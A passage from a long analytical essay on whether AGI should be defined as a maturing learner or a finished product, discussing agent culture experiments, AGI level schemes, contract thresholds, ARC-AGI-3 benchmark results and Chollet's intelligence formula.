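In the standard version, agents repeatedly extended earlier texts. In one run, notes about first meetings led to ideas for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and later to a master plan. Other texts combined these with maps of food. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected to look for food and soon died out. As one would expect, the family trees of texts stayed shallow when agents couldn't read artefacts.

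A longer memory cut both survival and output by about half. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the burden of extra text and concludes that culture grows better when agents store knowledge in the world around them. That may be true only of the model the researchers used, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, since current models cope with far longer inputs. Results of such experiments can depend heavily on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which ten generations of agents passed on advice about a game of giving. Cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5.

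The results are much better evidence of reuse than of improvement. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 links in the standard version and 102 in the version with plentiful food and longer memory. But the standard populations lasted four times as long, so their chains grew less than half as fast. The complexity score doesn't establish improvement either, because a more elaborate set of rules can be worse.

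In the village that adopted the double knot, the new nets caught more fish. Culture doesn't seem to have helped the populations in TerraLingua survive, since they lasted longest when no agent could read the artefacts. With only five runs per version, though, chance could explain much of the difference. One agent's path markers still helped others find food, and agents cooperated more when they could read what others had left. The standard populations kept elaborating their traditions, but these didn't make each generation better at living in its world.

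### What could no single agent have done?

Cumulative culture in the full sense should produce something that no single agent could have reached. This condition can be met trivially. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation without telling them that other agents existed. The agents completed the calculation together, but only through a shared store that each had been led to believe was its own. Neither could have finished alone, but only because the researchers had split the information between them.

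In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) report a more impressive case of pooling. Five copies of a model had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test only eight inputs per function. In one condition they also had a message board, though nobody told them to use it. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others not to run their tests until they had planned which inputs to try. Two OpenAI models gained about 0.1 each, and the other ten models gained little or nothing.

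Five copies that pool their results can have 40 tests of each function instead of eight. When each copy of the two OpenAI models had 32 tests of its own, the benefit of the board largely disappeared, so a single agent with enough tests would probably have done about as well. Each run also started from nothing, so no later generation could build on the first.

The two Claude runs on Fermat's Last Theorem come closer to cumulative culture, because the second team built on the first team's lemmas and produced a much shorter proof. Lean checked both proofs, so the improvement doesn't depend on another model's opinion of the text. But this is only two generations, and it isn't clear how much the first team's work helped the second.

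It is also unclear what "no single agent" means for a machine. No person lives long enough to get from stone tools to submarines, but an AI agent can run for as long as someone pays for the computing. Cook and colleagues' standard avoids this problem by requiring generations to do better than one continuous learner with the same total experience. Eichhorn and colleagues cite a study that made a similar comparison for language models. Its agents could copy one another's written skills or work out their own. Copying helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another do less searching, but neither model clearly beat independent learners at the same cost.

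## Does a developmental view make AGI too vague to test?

Cook and colleagues set their standard in advance. People who describe AGI as a learner that matures rarely do so, and critics find the idea too vague to test.

Critics raise four objections to a developmental view of AGI. Suppose a company announces an AGI that is still maturing. First, nobody can name the day it became an AGI. Second, the company can excuse any failure, such as a mistake on a tax return, by saying the system is immature. Third, it is unclear what a test measures, since a good result might be due to the model, its stored notes or corrections from thousands of users. Fourth, every learner seems to qualify to some degree, so a rival could call its spam filter a young AGI because the filter also learns from experience.

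### Two finished-product tests

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI". They judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. They separate generality, which is either narrow or general, from performance, which has several levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) presents these levels as shown below.

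| Level | Minimum performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | As good as the middle of a group of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo performed at a virtuoso level, but only in a narrow domain, while the first ChatGPT was general but its abilities were only emerging. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that a general system must also be able to learn new skills and ask a person for clarification when it needs to, but that it doesn't need a body.

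On this scheme, a system that does worse than most skilled adults isn't competent today, whatever it may become. The result still depends on who picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that several levels are harder to shift than a single threshold, but that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees instead.

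*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, giving a single score out of 100, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

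| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, because current models are far more capable. In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models.

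The total also depends on the weights. If storing long-term memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score about 51. If memory storage counted for nothing, GPT-5 would score about 63. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which, taken literally, would give both models a score of zero.

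The injured doctor, who can no longer form lasting memories, would lose all 10 points for storing them. She could score at most 90, so a machine with her abilities would not be an AGI. This result from a finished-product test fits the view that intelligence must include continued learning. The test isn't vague either, since an examiner can tell the system something on Monday and ask about it on Friday.

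### Why contracts and laws want a threshold

If one company's rights end when another builds AGI, both companies, and any judge who has to settle a dispute between them, need to know the date it happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows one such clause over several years. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. A later agreement, according to press reports, treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were due, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI by OpenAI.

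The profit test was precise, but it didn't measure intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent. A panel could examine the system itself, but experts who disagree about what AGI means would probably disagree about whether it had been achieved.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, replacing the arrival of AGI, which nobody could date, with fixed calendar dates. Under OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term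 "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Another of OpenAI's contracts might still depend on AGI. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in the company. GeekWire reports that Amazon must invest another $35 billion if OpenAI prepares to go public or reaches a milestone redacted in the public filing. Two days earlier, The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* had relayed a report that the milestone could be AGI, which Reuters could not verify. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". That doesn't rule out an AGI milestone, because reaching it would trigger Amazon's additional investment rather than end the deal.

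Laws need thresholds for similar reasons, but they can use ones that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is a poor guide to intelligence, but a company can work it out. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), and a release date is easy to establish.

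Companies' own safety rules can work the same way. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could apply that rule without deciding whether Astra was an AGI. So regulators can do a good deal without a definition of AGI, and a vague definition does less harm to the law than the history of the Microsoft clause might suggest.

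### Has anyone else found the moment of arrival?

Defining AGI as a finished product doesn't settle when it arrives, which weakens the objection that a maturing AGI never does. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AGI is already here. They began with a common finished-product definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. But they wrote that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them. They think we can recognise clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

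Seven months later Brockman, whose company was selling GPT-6 Astra, ended a briefing on the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected a single big moment but now said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is at least as vague as anything in the developmental view.

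Others would choose different dates. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI came with the first large language models, because learning to predict text requires broad knowledge of the world and lets a model attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks it hasn't come yet. He expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than people have and to learn much better.

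Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI. They argue that nobody can assess whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, would also do tasks that people can't, and would be measured by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

The *Nature* commentary takes the opposite view of speed. Chen and colleagues write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given standard is as good a player as one who needed one year. The two do play equally well, but most people would bet on the faster learner if both had to learn an unfamiliar game by next month. The finished-product and developmental views disagree about whether she is also more intelligent.

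Speed of adaptation is also harder to measure than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Suppose one system learns chess in a day and contract law in a month, while another takes a week to learn each. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much chess matters relative to contract law. The list of important things to learn also grows, as the list of valuable jobs does.

### Thresholds for things that grow

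A gradual process can still have a threshold. In most countries a person legally becomes an adult at eighteen because courts and banks need a fixed date, although nobody matures overnight. Medical licensing is a closer comparison because it depends on testing each person. An American doctor has to pass a series of exams and complete at least a year of supervised practice. In Britain, doctors also have to show about every five years that they are still fit to practise. The date on a doctor's licence is meaningful even though she may go on learning for forty years after she qualifies.

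Medical licensing doesn't follow Morris's principle, because it requires supervised practice, which is part of how a doctor acquires her skill. Regulators insist on it partly because an exam can sample only a few of the cases she will meet. AI examiners have a similar reason to care what a system was trained on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 proposal co-written by Morris, evaluates what a system can do and not how it does it, but recommends keeping the test questions private. If the answers were in a system's training data, a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle other questions.

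The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment on the Daily Nous article. He argues that a large enough table of ready-made answers could pass any typed test without intelligence, so good answers from a person and from a computer are different evidence. He considers it relevant that AI systems did not grow up or go to school. On this view, a system's history can make its test score more or less believable, but it can't replace a good score.

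Someone still has to decide where the threshold goes. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that definitions of AGI present value choices as technical matters. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) compare intelligence with health, since both words imply that some abilities are desirable. OpenAI's definition prioritizes economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing and speech 10 points, as many as mathematics. A judge born deaf would lose most of those points, though few people would call her less generally intelligent than a colleague who can hear.

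Developmental thresholds involve such choices too. Someone who requires an AGI to keep learning from its users values adaptability over predictability. A hospital might well prefer a system that keeps behaving as it did when staff tested it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues conclude that researchers should pursue several specific goals in place of AGI. That is good advice for many purposes, but it applies equally to both views. Supporters of the developmental view can choose a threshold as other people do, provided they say what it is for, so the lack of a natural point at which AGI arrives is not a special weakness of their view.

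### What takes the test?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark from Chollet's organisation, show how much can depend on what an examiner tests. Forlini reports that Astra scored 66% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 99.9% with an enhanced one. ARC Prize's own figure for the standard set-up was slightly lower. The model's weights were presumably the same both times. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* summarises Chollet as arguing that when a model does well only inside elaborate software that people wrote for it, the intelligence is in the software.

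*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. It acknowledges that, awkwardly, the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness, as if having a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

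Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a huge context window or a search tool to make up for a missing long-term memory. Suppose a law firm's assistant formats a contract correctly on Friday because it has read a note it made on Monday. Under Google DeepMind's approach, this would count as remembering, while Hendrycks and colleagues might say that the note hides the lack of a memory. Two finished-product tests can therefore give different results for the same assistant, although neither is based on a theory of growth.

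One version of the developmental view makes this problem worse, though the view did not create it. If intelligence grows in one model, or in a model with its notes, an examiner can test that model or that pair. If much of it is in the surrounding culture, the natural test subject is a whole society of models, users, libraries and tools. Such a test would credit the AI with its users' work, and a second society for comparison would be hard to find. The charge of vagueness is fair against anyone who says that "the system" is maturing without saying what the system includes. They can answer it by naming the parts before the test, then repeating the test without the human help, or without the notes, to see what each contributed.

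### Is a spam filter a young AGI?

If intelligence is the continuing process of learning, then a spam filter and Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses both seem to have a little of it, since both learn. This isn't necessarily a problem, because many useful concepts come in degrees. Every hill has some height, but people still agree that Everest is a mountain. Morris's levels also start low, since a general system no better than an unskilled person counts as an emerging AGI.

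The word "general" excludes most simple learners. However long a spam filter runs, it won't learn to plan a holiday. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this kind of requirement explicit by replacing the question "Is A an AGI?" with a longer one:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here T is a family of tasks, μ is how likely each task is to come up, Π is the measure of performance and B is the budget of resources. Roughly, the system must reach a set standard on all but a small share of the tasks. Suppose it may fail up to 10% of them, and a system succeeds at every legal task but fails at all laboratory work. It passes if laboratory work makes up 5% of the tasks and fails if it makes up 20%. The spam filter passes only if nearly all the tasks involve filtering spam.

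A supporter of the developmental view can use the same formula and let A gain experience before the test. The charge of vagueness then fails against most versions of the view, including Sutskever's and Turing's, because they concern learners that could take up many kinds of work. It does apply to Weinbaum and Veitas, whose formula for open-ended intelligence has no threshold that would separate an AGI from a busy market.

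### Can immaturity excuse every failure?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues warn that a poorly specified goal leads to claims that nobody can refute. "This system is an AGI that has not matured yet" could easily become such a claim, because its defenders could always explain a failure by saying that the system needs more experience.

Supporters of the finished-product view also make excuses for bad results, such as blaming the harness or pointing to the next version. But the result still applies to the system that was tested. The problem is worse for the developmental view, which gives a principled reason to discount a low score.

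Immaturity is sometimes a good excuse for failure. We don't worry about a six-month-old who can't talk, because we know from millions of other children that most say some words by about eighteen months. If a four-year-old says nothing, her parents take her to a doctor. Immaturity can explain a failure only if we know roughly when the ability should appear, and we have no such timetable for AI systems. They differ from one another far more than children do, and there may be no similar models to compare a new one with. Its maker would have to supply the timetable and could then be held to it.

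Medical training sets limits of this kind. In the United States, a candidate may attempt each step of the licensing exam no more than four times. A candidate who fails all four may be a slow developer who would have passed on the fifth, but the examiners accept that risk to protect patients.

Some researchers have tried to write comparable rules for machines. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a number, κ, for how much capability a system gains per unit of resources. To count as self-improving, a system must keep κ above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain and leave an auditable record of its changes. To count as a "Baby AGI", it must reach a higher value of κ in several domains and carry projects through at least 30 days. The auditors must publish that higher value before the audit begins. Under these rules, a company could not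 excuse a stagnant system as immature, because the system would have to show measured improvement.

The particular numbers are open to question, since a week of slight improvement in one domain is a low bar. A system that has already mastered a domain can't improve there, so it could fail a test of growth, just as an excellent surgeon gains little from another month of practice. A sensible rule would accept either high ability now or rapid progress towards it. Publishing the required rate in advance is still the right kind of answer to the charge of vagueness, because evidence could then show the claim to be false.

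The charge about excuses therefore still applies to anyone who calls a system an immature AGI without saying how much experience it needs and what it should be able to do afterwards. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old is an example, because he doesn't say how long its period of trial and error would last. A hospital that took it on would not know when to stop waiting.

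## How could a claim about maturing intelligence be tested?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems and tests both every month on a scale from 0 to 100. System A scores 80 at release and stays there. System B scores 50 at release and gains 5 points a month until it reaches 100 after ten months. B catches up with A at six months, so A scores higher on any earlier test and B scores higher on any later one. If the hospital cares about total work, A's advantage lasts longer, because B's average score since release catches up with A's only after twelve and a half months. A hospital with a one-year contract would get slightly more work from A, although B would be 20 points ahead by the end.

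Which system is better depends on when they are tested, but a test date alone doesn't make a claim testable. The claim also has to specify the starting state, including the weights, notes and tools. Otherwise B's maker could deliver a copy that had already spent six months at another hospital, and it would match A on its first day. The claim has to specify what experience is allowed, because B may need a consultant's comments on 1,000 cases a month to gain its 5 points. It needs a separate limit on elapsed time, since many copies of B could work through a year's cases in a morning. It also has to specify the range of tasks, because B's average would rise by the same 5 points if it gained 50 points at reading X-rays and nothing on nine other kinds of work. Finally, it needs a pass mark, or B's supporters could call any gain a success.

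B's maker could then write down a claim that B, starting from the released weights and an empty notebook, will score at least 80 across these ten kinds of work within six months, after no more than 6,000 cases with comments. If B scores 65 in the sixth month, the claim is false.

The hospital needs new questions each month, because B could otherwise improve just by remembering the old ones. But the new questions may turn out to be easier, so the hospital should also test a frozen copy of B, which keeps no notes and never changes its weights. If the frozen copy's score rises from 50 to 60 while B's rises from 50 to 80, only 20 of B's 30 points came from learning.

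### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed a formula that covers most of these points. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence, or skill-acquisition efficiency, over a chosen set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [w_T · θ_T · Σ_C p_C · GD/(P + E)]

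| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_T | The level of skill the system must reach on task T |
| w_T | How much the assessor values that task |
| C and p_C | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and its probability |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how much of a working solution goes beyond what practice alone would teach |
| P | Prior knowledge: how much of the solution the system had at the start |
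| E | Experience: how much relevant new information it got from practice |

Chollet expresses GD, P and E as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two learners reach the required level on a task where GD is 0.6. The first knew little beforehand (P = 0.2) and needed a fair amount of practice (E = 0.4), so its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1. The second, a large language model, needed much less practice (E = 0.1) but already had most of the solution from its training (P = 0.7). Its ratio is 0.6/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.75, so it counts as less intelligent than the first.

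That ranking depends on an estimate of P that nobody can make reliably. If the model's prior knowledge was actually 0.3, its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and it ranks as the more intelligent one. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, and a large model's training data is too large for anyone to say how much of a given solution it contained.

A model's output sometimes shows that it has seen related material in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing Chollet's newest benchmark, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles from an earlier benchmark. The model was given coloured grids as arrays of numbers, and its instructions didn't mention the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour. Its reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. It had almost certainly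 seen such puzzles in training, so P was above zero, but the colour names don't show by how much.

The formula leaves out elapsed time. A system that takes a century to learn something scores the same as one that takes a day, provided both use the same information. Accumulated knowledge doesn't raise the score either, because whatever B learned last month counts as prior knowledge this month. B could rise from 50 to 100 at the hospital without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Showing that B's intelligence had matured would require measuring how efficiently it learned unfamiliar tasks at release and again a year later.

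### Games without instructions

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tries to avoid the problem of prior knowledge by designing tasks in which very little of it helps. On 25 March 2026 it announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

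The games in ARC-AGI-3 assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The content of the tasks therefore excludes most of what a culture teaches, although methods such as taking good notes can still help. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

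To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people finished, and on that basis it says that humans can solve 100% of them, though this doesn't mean that a typical person can. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or about 42%.

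The benchmark scores how efficiently a player learns, using the number of actions it takes to complete each level on a first encounter. At launch, the score for a level was

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 100%

Here h is the number of actions the second-best human player took, and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio because otherwise an AI could waste half its actions and still score 50%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. The AI loses no points for time spent thinking between actions.

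### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Three weeks later ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient. It changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed the level, because one lucky early choice could give somebody an unusually short solution. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on the other levels could still score 100% for the whole game despite one weak level. If the second-best player took 20 actions, the median player 30 and an AI 40, the AI would score 25% under the old baseline and 56% under the new one.

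The September results are therefore not strictly comparable with those from March. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, but AI systems scored very low at the time, and a stronger model could gain more. The new rules can't explain most of the later rise, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% under them, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

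OpenAI suspected that the test was making its model forget. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the context window. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes during a game. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives scores on 55 unpublished games.

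| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter on its lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness on its highest, so the information it could keep from one move to the next mattered more than how much it reasoned at each move. For the developmental view, this is good evidence that learning within a task depends heavily on retaining what has been learned, but the learning here lasts for only one short game.

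Using the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human standard on 96% of levels and needed on average about half as many actions as the median successful player. It used its own compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

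Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether Astra or people learn more efficiently therefore depends on whether one counts actions or dollars, and Chollet's formula doesn't directly measure either.

By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% with an adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

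Much smaller systems also did well in ARC Prize's own competition, which ran them without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, though nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an open-source model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, reusable scripts and guesses they had rejected, and consulted them as they played. They learned each game without training the model's weights on the test games.

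A high score can also come from software that people designed for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but 0% on another game with or without the harness. The researchers who built the harness had studied only three of the public games. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public set with their own harness, but anyone can practise on those games, and a program can finish all of them by replaying moves recorded from people. Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence of learning, because Astra played hidden games and used features OpenAI had built for general use.

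### Why the organisers don't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is about learning, whereas capability-based definitions list what a system must already be able to do. When ARC Prize released its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later the gap in those data had closed, but ARC Prize still did not call Astra an AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

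That is a sound reason, because success at 55 short games can't show that a system could learn every skill. But ARC Prize has no list of skills that would be enough. It describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and makes a harder benchmark whenever models close it. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will test whether systems can produce new ideas. New benchmarks are useful for research, but if a perfect score never counts as AGI, the series can show only that a system falls short of it.

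The results show that an AI can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people who succeed at it. A critic who says that language models only repeat what they have read now has to explain how they work out goals that nobody told them. But ARC-AGI-3 measures fast learning in short, closed tasks, not System B's kind of growth over months of varied work. The model starts each game afresh, so what it writes in one game doesn't help it in the next.

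A small change would make ARC-AGI-3 a better test of whether intelligence matures. One copy of a system could play 50 games in a row and keep all its notes, while a second copy started each game with none. Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL make similar comparisons, but with tasks designed to share useful content. Because the games in ARC-AGI-3 share so little, a growing advantage for the copy with notes would suggest that it was getting better at learning, not just accumulating facts. The games would have to be harder, since a model that already scores 100% can't show any improvement.

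### Bakshi's constraints

ARC Prize tests learning with culture largely removed. Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) that a system without the right relation to a culture couldn't be generally intelligent. He lists 23 "structural constraints", meaning properties that any general intelligence would need, and discusses six in detail: symbols connected to the world, causal reasoning, a body, cultural transmission, participation in institutions, and the ability to deal with other agents' incentives. In his view, progress on one doesn't by itself bring progress on the others, so making models better at reasoning wouldn't help them meet most of the constraints.

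A strong form of the developmental view requires cultural transmission, meaning that a system must be able to inherit, reinterpret and extend knowledge. Bakshi thinks current models have only the products of this process. A model may have read every published judgment, but it has never decided a case and had later judges cite its opinion or explain why a new case was different.

By that standard, some AI systems may already take part. For instance, the second team of Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem inherited the first team's lemmas and improved on its proof. Bakshi could reply that two teams of one company's model aren't a culture, but he would then have to say how many generations or independent participants would be enough.

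He deserves credit for stating five predictions and what would refute each:

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Better grounding of symbols won't bring better causal reasoning | A correlation above 0.7 between the two across at least ten families of leading models within a year |
| Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates with transmission as strongly as institutional intelligence does, across at least ten comparisons between models |
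| No single advance brings proportional gains in both physical tasks and formal reasoning within one model generation | One model shows gains on both that are within a factor of two, with the same weights |
| Training with suitable incentives improves coordination between agents | A comparable model with standard training does as well in at least five evaluations |
| No single innovation improves several constraints at once | One innovation brings significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels, and two independent groups review the result |

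These predictions are much more precise than "the system is still maturing", but they don't test the requirement of cultural transmission. Only the prediction about institutional intelligence mentions it, and Bakshi suggests measuring it by how well a model handles a new kind of task after a few examples. A model could do this well without leaving anything for a successor. An isolated genius would pass this test, but a village that carefully preserved its nets and slowly improved them might fail it.

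Bakshi's statistical test could also reject the prediction even if it were true. Bakshi counts the two correlations as equally strong if they agree within a 95% confidence interval. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so causal reasoning could have almost no relation to transmission and still count as equally strong.

Another weakness of the prediction about grounding is that newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores on different tests rise together, much as people's scores do in the positive manifold. A correlation above 0.7 could therefore appear even if grounding did not improve causal reasoning. Bakshi recognises that shared training data and designs can make results misleading, and asks for comparisons between families of models rather than between versions of one. This helps, but competing companies still train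 on much of the same material and adopt one another's methods.

Some of Bakshi's evidence is also already out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, but the best entry in the following year's competition scored only about 24% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. He takes this as evidence that progress failed to transfer. Faisal reports, however, that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, with the best reaching 91.25%. Bakshi could reply, perhaps correctly, that they needed new methods, but a difficulty that lasted less than two years is weak evidence of a structural barrier.

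Even if all five predictions came true, they would support only Bakshi's claim that the constraints are separate, not his claim that general intelligence needs each of them. He concedes that the need to take part in cultural transmission is harder to show than the need for its products. A more direct test would apply Cook and colleagues' method to a wide range of unfamiliar work, comparing successive generations with a lone learner that has the same total experience. If the lone learner did as well, that would suggest that cultural transmission is at most useful for general intelligence, not necessary.

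### What would count against the developmental view?

Different results would count against different versions of the view. The claim about origin, that intelligence has to grow, is hard to refute because its supporters can count any training as growth. It would fail if engineers wrote a general intelligence directly, as Turing's sixty programmers might have done, but nobody expects this. Sutskever's narrower version, that a new system will need a period of trial and error on the job, is easier to test. Researchers could give a newly released system the written background for a wide range of jobs and compare its work with that of people who had five years' experience in each. Sutskever would be wrong if the system matched them on its first day and did not improve with a further year of learning.

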